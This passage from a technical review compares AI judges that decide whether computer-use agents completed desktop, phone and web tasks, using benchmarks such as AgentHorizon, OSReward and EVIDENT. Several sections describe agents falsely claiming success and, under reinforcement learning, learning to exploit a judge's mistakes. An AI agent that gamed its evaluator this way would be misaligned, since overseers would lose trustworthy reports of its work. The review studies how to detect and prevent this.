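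| First screenshot and last two | less than half a point | 5–7% |
| No red circles | no loss | 5–7% |
| One to sixteen final screenshots | varies by 2–3 points, no trend | – |
| No thoughts, actions kept | 1.8 points lower | 11.6% |
| No thoughts and no actions | 7.2 points lower | 22.7% |

Rerunning the same judge on the same input with random sampling changed 6–9% of its verdicts. The effect of the visual changes is no larger than this noise, but removing all the text has a much larger effect.

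The last two columns also show how often the text helped and how often it misled, because every changed verdict either creates an error or corrects one. In every 1,000 verdicts, removing the thoughts changed 116 and reduced the number of correct ones by 18, so about 67 became wrong and 49 became right. Some of those changes are random, but the agent's reasoning seems to have misled the judges nearly as often as it helped them. Removing the actions as well made about 150 verdicts wrong and 78 right, compared with the standard input.

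### Do judges read the story more than the screen?

The experiments by Sun and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that verdicts depend far more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots, and that this explains the false successes.

Every one of these tests included at least the final screenshot, so the results show that a judge with the full text history gains little from additional screenshots from the end of the run. They don't show how well it would do with no screenshots. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues did remove the final view for one small model, and its precision and recall each fell by about four points.

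Most of the loss, 5.4 of the 7.2 points, also came from removing the actions after the thoughts were already gone. "Narrative" is an odd word for a list of clicks and typed text. A log entry containing "budget.csv" is evidence of what the agent typed, even if it doesn't prove that the save worked.

In the Ubuntu runs, though, removing the agent's thoughts still leaves part of its account in the log, because a click is logged with the agent's own description of its target. From an entry such as "click the Documents folder", the judge can learn what the agent believed it was clicking.

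On the web, removing all the text caused a drop several times the 7.2-point average. The researchers attribute this to information in typed text that the last few screenshots can't show. Another probable reason is that a judge without the action log may have no answer to evaluate. Web agents return their final answer through an action called "stop", and under the judging prompt, a run fails if the user asked for an answer and the agent gave none.

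Finally, overall accuracy doesn't separate accepting failed runs from rejecting successful ones. If confident claims cause false successes, removing the thoughts should make judges accept fewer failed runs, though they might also reject more successful ones. An average loss of 1.8 points is compatible with that pattern and with the opposite one. It is plausible that confident claims mislead judges, and the "git status" case fits that explanation, but the ablations don't establish it.

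### What happens on longer runs

Sun and colleagues also tested eight judges on runs from OSWorld, using the benchmark's scripts as the reference. Accuracy fell from 76% on shorter runs to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and the reported false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute the decline to the input, because the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task was completed.

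The "false-positive rate" here seems to be a share of all runs, not of failed runs as elsewhere. Wrong acceptances made up 88% of all errors. If that share holds for long runs, where 43% of the verdicts were wrong, about 38% of all long runs were wrongly accepted, which is almost exactly the reported rate. The same calculation gives 21% for short runs. If the rate is a share of all runs, part of its increase may come from long runs failing more often, which gives a judge more failures to accept. The scripts also make mistakes, which will account for some of the disagreements.

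The explanation could still fit the earlier result that up to sixteen final screenshots made no consistent difference. That test averaged over runs of all lengths, and in a 100-step run the last sixteen screenshots leave out more than four fifths of the history. The judge has to rely on the agent's text for the rest, so the agent's account is most useful in long runs, where the judge also has the least evidence to check it against.

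### Training the judge to doubt the account

One response is to keep the text and train the judge to be more sceptical. Sun and colleagues trained two open models, called OS-Shepherd, on runs where several strong judges agreed on the verdict. They then used a short round of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 difficult runs, most of them false successes. The smaller model started from Qwen3.5-9B and gets the same input as all the other judges.

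| Hard set | Successes accepted, of 86 | Failures accepted, of 198 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84 | 170 | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 57 | 84 | 61.9% |

Training halved the number of failed runs the judge accepted, even though the judge still saw all of the agent's text. The trained judge also rejected 27 more successful runs, so much of the change is a stricter threshold, and the researchers describe the reinforcement-learning stage in similar terms. The tradeoff was better on the full set, where balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3%.

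### Leaving the account out of the reward

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) withholds the agent's responses from the judge, because the agent may claim success when the task has failed. The system trains agents without human labels. One model invents tasks, the agent attempts them, and a model judge supplies the reward. The judge gets every screenshot, because on some tasks success is visible only by comparing the screen before and after an action. The system asks the judge several times and accepts a run only if most of the answers are yes, or all of them in a stricter version.

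These choices aim at false positives, which Yang and colleagues found more harmful in training than false negatives. The formula they use for reinforcement learning suggests why. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training signal for each attempt is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If eight attempts all fail but the judge accepts one because its closing message is convincing, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training then makes every output in the accepted run more likely, including any claims the agent wrote along with its actions. The agent could therefore learn to write claims that convince the judge.

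Now suppose one of the eight attempts succeeds but the judge marks it as a failure. All eight rewards are zero, so no attempt scores higher than the others and the agent learns nothing from the group. This wastes a good example but doesn't reinforce bad behavior.

Repeated votes remove some accidental acceptances, but they would do little against a claim that fools the judge every time. Leaving out the responses removes the claim. On OSWorld, the complete method raised the success rates of two small agents by 14% and 63% relative to their starting rates. Those gains come from the whole system, including the invented tasks and further training on the test tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the judge's input.

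A judge that isn't shown the agent's responses, such as WebJudge, can't fully check tasks that ask for information. ZeroGUI also trains on some deliberately impossible tasks, where the correct response is to output "FAIL", which a screenshot can't show. In such cases, a judge can be given the agent's final answer without the agent's reasons for believing it is right.

ZeroGUI's input may also explain why extra screenshots made no consistent difference in OSReward but helped in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, where going from two to ten raised the ZeroGUI judge's recall by 14 points. If that test left out the agent's responses, as ZeroGUI's original design does, the judge had no text describing earlier steps, so the extra screenshots added more information. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies used different runs and prompts.

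Other published prompts treat the agent's text differently. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) uses ZeroGUI's prompt, in which the judge describes each screenshot before considering the whole run. To evaluate single steps, it adapts a prompt from the OpenCUA project that combined the current screenshots with the agent's reasoning from the previous step. The team simplified this prompt because it was so closely tied to that reasoning. Scores from the two prompts are therefore based on different kinds of evidence, which complicates comparisons between them.

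### Reasoning in the judgment of a single action

*Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of reasoning doing harm. Its judge evaluates one action at a time while the agent is working. A small model proposes four versions of the next step, and the judge estimates the probability that each is right. If the best one scores high enough, the agent uses it; otherwise, a larger model writes the step.

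The judge normally gets the task, the current screenshot, the previous actions and the proposed action, but not the small model's reasoning. Mao and colleagues tested changes to this input on 1,795 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks with known correct actions. Each row after the first shows one change to the standard input. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the judge's scores separate right actions from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

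| Input to the judge | Correct steps | Separation of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.6% | 0.807 |
| No previous actions | 64.6% | 0.766 |
| No screenshot | 63.1% | 0.764 |
| Small model's reasoning added | 62.5% | 0.756 |
| Screenshot from another task | 60.8% | 0.673 |

Adding the reasoning lowered accuracy about as much as removing the screenshot. The system was right only without the reasoning on 119 steps and only with it on 45. A misleading screenshot lowered accuracy more than either change, so this judge evidently does use the screenshot. The larger model alone got 63.8% of the steps right, so adding the reasoning eliminated the system's entire advantage over it.

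These figures cover single actions and measure the combined system, with its larger model as a fallback, so they are weak evidence about verdicts on whole runs. Three features of the test also made the agent's reasoning less useful to the judge. Each screenshot was centred on the correct element, so the judge could already see the part of the page it needed. The small model chose the right action only 43% of the time when working alone, so its reasoning often supported a wrong action. And the judge returned a probability directly, without first writing an analysis in which it could have questioned that reasoning.

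### When the reasoning helps

During a run, the agent may note details from screens the judge never sees, such as a price on the tenth screen, a warning on the thirtieth and a folder name on the fiftieth. If the judge sees only the last five screenshots, those notes are its only description of the earlier screens. This would explain why removing the agent's thoughts in OSReward lowered accuracy on average, despite the false successes. On phone runs, too, GPT-5-mini gained slightly from the agent's reasoning when it had only three screenshots.

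The agent's reasoning should help most when it describes something on a missing screen that other evidence can confirm. If the agent notes that a filter is set to four stars, and the log contains a click on "4 stars" followed by a shorter list of results, the note is probably right. The judge can also use the note to decide which screenshot to check. The Universal Verifier's text-only pass serves a similar purpose.

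The agent's account should do the most harm when the judge already has the relevant screenshot, because a correct description then adds little and a wrong one can lead the judge to discount what the screenshot shows. Claims of success are the riskiest part, because they answer the question the judge has to decide without adding evidence. A designer could remove claims such as "The task is complete" and keep descriptions of the screen such as "The filter shows four stars." None of these studies tests that division, and it would be hard to automate because agents often put both in one sentence.

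How the verdict is used also matters. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text history when judges label runs for a reward model. That is reasonable for a fixed collection of runs, because the agents wrote their accounts without feedback from the judge. In reinforcement learning, training keeps changing the agent and favours whatever wording earns a reward, so a judge that handled the agent's text well at the start may accept more and more failures without changing itself.

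## Runs of a hundred steps and more: AgentHorizon on desktop tasks

Lù and colleagues published AgentHorizon, a benchmark for judges, in October 2026. It has 1,373 items, each with an instruction, a recording of someone working at a desktop computer, and a label for whether the recording satisfies the instruction. Because people made the recordings, there is no agent's account of the work, and a judge must rely on only the screenshots and the action log.

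The median item in AgentHorizon has 121 steps and the longest has 358, whereas almost no phone run in MobileJudgeBench had more than 48 screenshots. The tasks cover 112 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux, and most use two of them. But the recordings average only about 12 minutes, while the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

### Failures made by swapping instructions

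Annotators wrote instructions in pairs that differ in a requirement affecting success, then carried out and recorded both tasks. Each pair of instructions and recordings gives four items:

| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | success | failure |
| Instruction B | failure | success |

This design removes clues that judges can normally use. A failed agent run often contains a loop, a crash or an error message, so a judge can reject it without checking the instruction closely. In AgentHorizon, the same competent recording appears once as a success and once as a failure. A judge that ignores the instruction must give both the same verdict, so it can do no better than chance. However, these failures are all near misses, and Lù and colleagues caution that they don't represent agent failures in general.

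The 425 pairs gave 850 candidate successes and 850 candidate failures. Reviewers excluded 327 of the successes because they could not resolve doubts about them, but kept every failure. This makes some sense, since a run fails if it violates even one requirement. But the high exclusion rate suggests that people find these recordings hard to judge. Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent annotators agree on the labels, so nobody knows how close to 100% a good judge could get.

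Annotators sorted the failures into three types. In a *critical mistake* (273 items), the agent misses the main goal. In a *bad side effect* (232), it reaches the goal but also does something harmful or costly that the user didn't request. In a *misunderstanding* (339), it gets a detail wrong without causing wider harm. Six failures have no type.

### A pentagon in place of a triangle

One instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, made in the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP. In the 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon instead, presumably because the other instruction in the pair asked for one. The person then recolours the artwork, assembles the final image and exports it, all as requested except that the accent is the wrong shape.

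A judge that checks only for a finished logo, the right colours and an exported file will miss the mistake. To catch it, the judge has to compare the shape on the canvas with one word in the instruction. The pentagon is still there after the export, but it is easy to overlook when everything else went well. On phones, last-frame anchoring led judges to reject successes that the last screen didn't show, but here a plausible ending can lead them to accept a failure.

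Other intermediate errors may not show in the final image. The exported logo could look perfect even if the person had used the wrong source file or sent a draft to the wrong colleague.

### What a judge can tell from the last screen or the log

Lù and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which ones a judge needs. The table shows three of their five tests.

| Instruction | Screenshots | Action log | Successes accepted, of 251 | Failures accepted, of 273 | Balanced accuracy |
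|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | final only | no | 104 | 118 | 49.1% |
| Yes | none | yes | 205 | 181 | 57.7% |
| No | all | yes | 246 | 273 | 49.0% |

When shown only the instruction and the final screenshot, the judge accepted 41% of successes and 43% of failures, which is no better than chance. This is largely because both recordings in a pair typically end with finished work in the same programs, and the requirement that only one of them meets may concern something the person did many steps earlier.

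The timing of the screenshots may make this worse. Turing, which supplied the annotators, made what appears to be the same dataset and describes it in *Evaluating Computer-Use Agents With 900+ Paired Tasks and Structured Failure Modes*. Turing's harness took a screenshot before each action. If AgentHorizon uses those screenshots, the last one doesn't show the result of the last action.

The 49.1% figure does not apply to the last-screen judges for web agents, because those judges also received the action log and usually the agent's reasoning. AgentHorizon did not test the final screenshot together with the log.

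When shown only the log, the judge did slightly better than chance, accepting 82% of the successful runs but also 66% of the failed ones. The log can show a file name the person typed, for example, but its record of a drag across a canvas doesn't show how many corners the resulting shape has.

The third row confirms that the design works. When the judge was given the complete record but no instruction, it accepted 519 of 524 runs, because nearly all of them look like competent work.

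The obvious missing test is one with the instruction, all the screenshots and the log, so the ablation can't show how much the screenshots add on these items. The published results don't fill the gap either, because 251 successes and 273 failures match none of the benchmark's three subsets:

| Subset | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 227 | 301 |
| Easier | 234 | 449 |
| Development | 62 | 100 |
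| Ablation | 251 | 273 |

The number of failures equals the number of critical mistakes in the whole benchmark. If the ablation used exactly those mistakes, it left out side effects and misunderstandings. But Lù and colleagues don't explain how they selected the failures, and the match could be a coincidence.

The nearest comparison is Qwen 3.6 27B, which appears to be the model used in the ablation. Given the instruction, all the screenshots and the actions, it scored 77.6% on the hard subset and 96.0% on the easier one. If it scored in that range on the ablation items with the same evidence, adding the screenshots to the log would improve balanced accuracy by about 20 points or more. This estimate is rough because the scores come from different items, but it suggests that the screenshots matter a great deal.

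### The whole run at once or one file at a time

The main experiment compares direct and agentic judges. To fit every step into a direct judge's single request, Lù and colleagues shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, about 8% of the pixels in a 1920 by 1080 screen. Letters 16 pixels high on such a screen would be four or five pixels high in the judge's copy. For four of the nine direct judges, they also combined each group of four consecutive screenshots into one image, as a two-by-two grid.

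An agentic judge reads the run from files instead of receiving it in its input. Its prompt directs it to a text file with the goal and the sequence of actions, where each step links to a screenshot stored on the same machine. The judge can open any of the screenshots and must view at least one before giving a verdict. It can also read a structured version of the log. The models run in harnesses built mainly for programming, such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Lù and colleagues mention shrinking screenshots only for the direct judges, so the agentic judges probably saw sharper images.

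The table gives results on the hard subset for the eight models tested both ways and for Claude Opus 4.7. "Good accepted" is recall, and "bad rejected" is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

| Model | Direct: good accepted | Direct: bad rejected | Direct: balanced | Tools: good accepted | Tools: bad rejected | Tools: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
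| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 95.2% | 43.9% | 69.5% | 77.1% | 52.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.8% | 42.5% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 44.5% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 49.4% |
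| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% |

Tools raised balanced accuracy for four models and lowered it for the other four. GPT-5.5 gained 12.3 points, while Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7.2. The direct version of Qwen, a much smaller open model, almost matched Google's best agentic judge.

The separate rates are more consistent than the balanced scores. With tools, six of the eight models rejected more of the failed runs, and five of those six also accepted fewer of the successful ones. For most models, switching to tools mainly made the judge stricter. Only GPT-5.5 improved on both rates, accepting about 35 more of the 227 successes and about 28 fewer of the 301 failures. With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 12 fewer failures but also 42 fewer successes.

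Qwen as a direct judge would keep nearly every good example for training, but more than a third of the runs it accepted on the hard subset were failures. With GPT-5.5 and tools, failures made up about 16% of accepted runs, but the judge would discard 28% of the good examples.

### How the hard subset was chosen

The hard subset may put agentic judges at a disadvantage, because such judges' errors determined which items it contains. Three open models, one of them an older Qwen, judged every item eight times with tools. Items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard subset, and the rest into the easier one. An agentic Qwen judge is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the older Qwen, so its low score on the hard subset could partly reflect this selection.

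The way the easier subset was selected should favour agentic judges, but Qwen 3.6 27B still did better there as a direct judge (96.0%) than as an agentic one (93.6%). So selection probably doesn't explain all of its 7.2-point loss from tools, though it may exaggerate it. GPT-5.5 did better with tools on both subsets and gained 8.2 points on the easier one.

### Eight to thirty screenshots out of 121

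Agentic judges opened surprisingly few screenshots. The table gives averages per run over the whole benchmark. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file.

| Model | Screenshots opened | Tool calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 514,000 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 24.2 | 1,393,000 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 554,000 | $0.66 |
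| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.4 | 20.0 | 324,000 | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.0 | 8.1 | 243,000 | self-hosted |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 2.3 | 102,000 | self-hosted |

GPT-5.5 opened about a tenth of the screenshots in a typical run, and Claude Opus 4.7 about a fifteenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened about a quarter but was less accurate than GPT-5.5. Among the agentic judges, which screenshots a judge opens and how well it interprets them seem to matter more than how many it opens.

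Opening too few screenshots is a risk, though. Gemma 4 31B opened an average of one per run, the minimum the prompt allowed, so it was judging mostly from the action log. It accepted 68% of the failed runs. The other Gemma model opened an average of 1.2 and accepted 72%. These are the only two models that rejected fewer failed runs with tools than without them.

An agentic judge isn't cheap even when it reads selectively, because each tool call normally resends the conversation so far, and the same log and screenshots can count towards the input many times. At GPT-5.5's average cost, judging all 1,373 runs once would cost about $550. Human review would cost far more, since AgentHorizon's second-stage reviewers alone spent 1.2 hours on each recording. Some benchmarks combine agentic judging with human review. In *WeaveBench*, whose agentic judge also runs on GPT-5.5, a co-author spot-checked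 every verdict against the run.

### Side effects that judges reject but don't name

When a judge rejected a run, it also had to name the type of failure. All the judges had trouble identifying side effects:

| Model, with tools | Critical mistakes named | Side effects named | Misunderstandings named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 24.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 12.1% | 71.4% |
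| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 7.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4% | 5.6% | 74.3% |

GPT-5.5 failed to name three quarters of the side effects correctly, but it must often have rejected those runs and called the failure something else. The hard subset has 301 failures, of which 107 are side effects, and GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted only about 30 failures of any type. Even if all 30 were side effects, it rejected at least 77 runs with side effects, yet it named only 56 side effects correctly in the whole benchmark. The same calculation for Gemini gives at least 76 rejected on the hard subset, against 17 correctly named in the whole benchmark.

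The definitions make this confusion likely. In one Trello and Slack task, the person completed a project-management workflow and then posted an update to #all-staff, which was the wrong channel for the paired instruction. A judge could reasonably see this as a misunderstood detail. The annotators counted it as a side effect because everyone in the organisation can read the message and someone has to clean up after it. To name the type correctly, a judge has to notice the mistake and estimate its harm.

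Some judges did overlook side effects completely. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the Slack run, which GPT-5.5 rejected, and also a 195-step run in which the person published changelog content that nobody had requested. Such actions are hard to find when a judge opens only selected screenshots, because the instruction doesn't mention them. A judge looking for evidence of each requirement would open the screenshot of the finished Trello board, but nothing in the instruction would lead it to an extra post. The Universal Verifier therefore has a separate step for unrequested changes.

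Claude also made the opposite mistake, rejecting a run that the annotators and GPT-5.5 considered complete because the person had supposedly stored a copy of a software project in the wrong folder. A judge told to look for deviations may reject runs over ones that don't matter.

### The harness changes the verdict too

Lù and colleagues ran some models in several harnesses with the same prompt and items. On the hard subset, the results were:

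| Model | Harness | Good accepted | Bad rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 70.9% | 83.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Codex | 70.5% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | OpenCode | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | OpenHands | 58.1% | 44.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini CLI | 58.6% | 45.5% | 52.1% |
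| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 25.1% | 67.1% | 46.1% |

Qwen's score varied by 20 points depending on the harness, nearly three times the gap between its direct and agentic versions in the main comparison. Some of this variation may come from formatting, because the benchmark counts a missing or malformed verdict as an error. Flash Lite's balanced accuracy changed less, but the share of good runs it accepted fell from 59% to 25% with the switch to OpenHands. Changing the harness can evidently make a judge much stricter even when its instructions stay the same.

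These differences make it hard to tell what caused the main result. GPT-5.5's 12-point gain could come from choosing its own screenshots, but it could also come from the extra turns an agentic judge has to reason and revisit evidence, the sharper images it probably sees, or the way its harness manages the input. Qwen's loss is just as hard to explain, although Qwen still scored six points lower with its best harness than when judging directly.

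The four direct judges that received merged images had the four highest direct scores, and GPT-5.5, which received separate screenshots, came fifth. Lù and colleagues tested no model with both formats, so merging might have helped or made no difference.

### A direct judge with full-size screenshots

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a direct judge every screenshot at full size, which suggests that small images may have held back GPT-5.5. The benchmark divides 305 desktop tasks into subgoals, an average of nine per task, and at each step the judge decides which subgoal the agent is working on and whether the agent has completed it. The runs average 55 steps. The judge also gets the agent's reasoning, and each screenshot has the action drawn on it.

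The team first asked a model about each combination of step and subgoal separately, which would take about 500 calls for an average run just to identify the subgoals. They then tried one call per step, giving the model a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had addressed. But these calls kept reusing information from previous ones, so the team put the whole run into a single request. Such requests could reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them.

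The best of these models correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator. At its highest reasoning setting, it cost about $0.82 per run. The smallest GPT-5.6 model reached 91.2% for about $0.05.

So a direct judge can come close to human accuracy on runs of this length if the model can take all the screenshots at full size. It may not do as well on AgentHorizon, where the runs are twice as long and the failures were designed to look like successes. In OSWorld-Pro, 65% of the subgoals were complete, so a judge could reach 65% accuracy by marking every one complete. The models are also newer than GPT-5.5. A better test would run GPT-5.5 as a direct judge on AgentHorizon with full-size screenshots, if its input limit allowed.

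### Does it help to look at one screenshot at a time?

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of whether irrelevant screenshots distract a judge. They took 123 desktop, phone and web runs that could each be judged from a single decisive screenshot, which an agentic GPT-5.5 judge had identified. A direct judge on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B always received that screenshot. They then added either other screenshots from the same run or noise images with the same number of tokens.

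As the number of real screenshots grew, precision fell from 56% to 45% and recall rose slightly. The judge accepted more failed runs even though it still had the decisive screenshot. Noise images didn't cause a similar decline, so input length alone doesn't explain it. The content of the other screenshots seems to have interfered with this model's use of the decisive one. A stronger model might be less affected, and the test excluded runs whose outcome depends on several screenshots.

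SeekJudge avoids the problem by reading one screenshot at a time for its detailed checks. It first turns the run into a short text description of every step. One model reads that text and can send another model a specific question about any screenshot, for up to eight rounds. With the same two models and the same text, allowing these questions raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 72.6% to 74.9% on 278 runs. This comparison comes closer than AgentHorizon does to isolating the value of choosing screenshots, and the gain is small. The text already contains much of what the judge needs, so the questions have less to add.

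On the same 278 runs, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 70.3%, while an independent human expert had a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 84.1%. The agentic judge was therefore stricter than the expert, and its recall was close to the 71.8% it reached on AgentHorizon's hard subset. Its precision may be slightly inflated, because the same judge had flagged 51 labels for review while the benchmark was being built, and human annotators then changed 12 of them.

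Wan and colleagues also trained two agents on tasks from three parts of OSWorld, with a 9B version of SeekJudge as the reward. Averaged over both agents, success on held-out tasks was 3.3 points higher than when the benchmark's own scripts were the reward, even though those scripts also measured the final success rate. With another model judge, CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots in one request, one of the agents learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The share of its training runs that CUAJudge accepted rose by 30 points, but the share that passed the scripts rose by only 5. With SeekJudge, the increases were 14 and 10 points. Reading one screenshot at a time may explain only part of this difference. The two judges were also trained differently, and SeekJudge gives a graded score while CUAJudge gives a yes or no.

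## Fitting a whole run into the judge's input: extracted text and pruned video

In OSWorld-Pro, the direct judge could read every screenshot at full size only because one family of models accepted such large requests. With a smaller input limit, a designer has to either shrink the screenshots to fit the whole run in at once, which makes small print unreadable, or show the judge a few sharp screenshots at a time, which keeps it from connecting steps that are far apart.

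Suppose a run has 48 screenshots and the input has room for eight at full size. Shrinking all 48 to fit leaves each with a sixth of its pixels. Reading the run in six windows of eight keeps them at full size. But if the task is to book the cheaper of two hotels, and one price appears at step 5 and the other at step 40, no window contains both prices.

*EVIDENT* avoids this choice by converting every screenshot into text, which takes up less room than an image. ExeVRM, a judge trained on recordings of runs, keeps the images but deletes the parts that are blank or unchanged.

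### A text record of every screen

*EVIDENT* has 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. It tests whether the agent completed the task and whether it saw the evidence for its answer. For each task, people listed the facts that had to appear on a screen. For example, an agent that recommends compact furniture for occasional guests must have seen that a guest can sleep on it.

The judge works in three steps:

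1. A vision model goes through the screenshots and writes down the readable text, including prices, dates and selected options. It lists icons, badges and photos separately with their positions, such as a shield-shaped icon at the top right of the third product card. Its prompt forbids it to decide whether the agent succeeded or to compare the screens with the final answer.
2. Working from this text alone, the model splits the agent's answer into claims. It looks for entries that support each claim and each required fact, and quotes them.
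3. The model checks the quoted evidence again and gives the verdict. It sees only the entries that it cited in step 2.

In one run, a user with a finance background and no technical training wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended Google's certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The extracted text contained the course's name and the words "Professional Certificate", both from a card on the home page, but nothing about beginners, so the judge could detect that the part of the answer about beginners didn't come from the website.

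A full text record is especially useful for this kind of check, because showing that the agent never saw something requires checking every screen. The judge can still read the record carelessly. In the same run, it at first accepted the course title as proof of what the course covers, although the task required a description or curriculum as evidence. The researchers corrected this themselves in the published example.

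### The same runs with four kinds of input

To test the extracted text, the researchers varied the judge's input while keeping the judge model (Qwen3-VL-235B), the runs and the human labels the same. They compared the text with three ways of using the screenshots directly: the whole run in shrunken images, windows of eight screenshots, and windows of eight plus the text read from earlier ones.

The human labels have four categories: the agent failed, it gave a successful answer without seeing the required evidence, it saw the evidence but made claims that went beyond it, or everything in its answer was supported. The table shows how often the judge chose the same category as people.

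| Input to the judge | Runs of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text of the whole run | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunken | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Windows of eight, plus earlier text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Windows of eight | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Extracted text scores at least 17 points higher in every group. Over all 126 labelled runs, the judge agreed with people on 115, or 91.3%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.864. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, so even the windowed judges did much better than guessing.

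The researchers write that using screenshots directly does worse, especially on longer runs, but the table supports this only weakly. Shrunken screenshots did slightly better on the longest runs than on the middle group. The overall figure implies that the middle group had only about 36 runs, so the rise from 89% to 97% amounts to about three runs.

The results for short runs also suggest that input size isn't the whole explanation. Seventeen screenshots need much less shrinking than 50, yet the judge with shrunken images was already 17 points behind. Extraction has the model read each screen in a separate step before it considers the verdict, then find evidence for one claim at a time. Either step could improve the verdict even if every screenshot fitted at full size.

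The results for the windowed judges support the same conclusion. In the last window, a judge given the earlier text has eight sharp images and a written record of everything before them, which is close to what the extraction judge has. But on runs of more than 17 steps, this windowed judge agreed with people only 58% of the time, the same as without the earlier text. Perhaps the text left out the icons and photos, or the judge had no procedure for matching it to the claims. The researchers also don't explain how they combined the verdicts from different windows.

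Finally, these percentages measure a harder judgment than whether a run succeeded. With extracted text, the same judge disagreed with people about task success on only one of the 126 runs, and nearly all its other disagreements concerned the evidence. The researchers don't report success judgments separately for the screenshot judges, which may also have agreed with people there. The comparison is strong evidence for extraction when a judge has to trace claims back to screens, but it doesn't show a gain of 17 to 39 points on verdicts about success alone.

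### What the extractor misses or makes up

The judge can't recover a detail that the extractor left out. In one run, an agent recommended a piece on Chairish, a vintage furniture site, and mentioned its round tabletop and slim legs. Both were visible in the product photo, but the extracted text didn't describe them. As a result, none of three judge models recognised the answer as fully supported, although the human annotator did.

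In another run, the user wanted the agent to choose a family-friendly recreation area using photos. The agent looked at the photos but claimed that they showed a child playing in the sand, which the annotators did not find. The GPT and Gemini judges had extracted only text, so they wrongly decided that the agent had never seen the required photos. The Qwen judge wrongly accepted the claim about the child.

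Agreement by type of task shows the same weakness. Qwen matched the human category on 95% of tasks that depended on wording and 93% of those that depended on the user's circumstances, but only 86% of those that depended on images, icons or layout.

An extractor that knew what the agent had claimed could look for the tabletop and the legs, but it might also report details that aren't there. Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction from their captioner for this reason, and the ban on comparing screens with the final answer offers similar protection. But the extractor then has to guess which visual details will matter, and a product photo contains far more of them than anyone would write down.

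The extractor can also write something false. Its prompt allows it to replace slightly garbled text with the most plausible Korean product term if it notes the uncertainty. This will usually repair the text, but it could also turn an unusual product name into a common one. In the spreadsheet task, an extractor that misread "Downloads" as "Documents" would produce a clean line of text, while a judge looking at a blurry screenshot might notice that the word is hard to read.

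Text extraction can omit evidence, which tends to make a judge reject good runs, or invent it, which can make the judge accept bad ones. One check suggests that omissions seldom led the judge to wrongly report missing evidence. Three annotators with the full screenshots reviewed all 27 runs by the Gemini agent that the judge had marked as successful answers without the required evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. If the extractor had often dropped the decisive fact, the annotators would have found it in the screenshots. But this check covers only one agent and gives no separate figure for visual tasks, where omissions are the greater worry. It also can't reveal invented evidence in the runs that the judge accepted.

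### A run as a video

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ExeVRM (Execution Video Reward Model) to assess a run from only the instruction and the images. It receives neither the action log nor the agent's reasoning, so it can assess agents that record their work in different formats.

The video is a slideshow with one screenshot per step, taken after the action and shown for one second. A message that appears and disappears between two screenshots is missing from the video, as it is from an ordinary run record.

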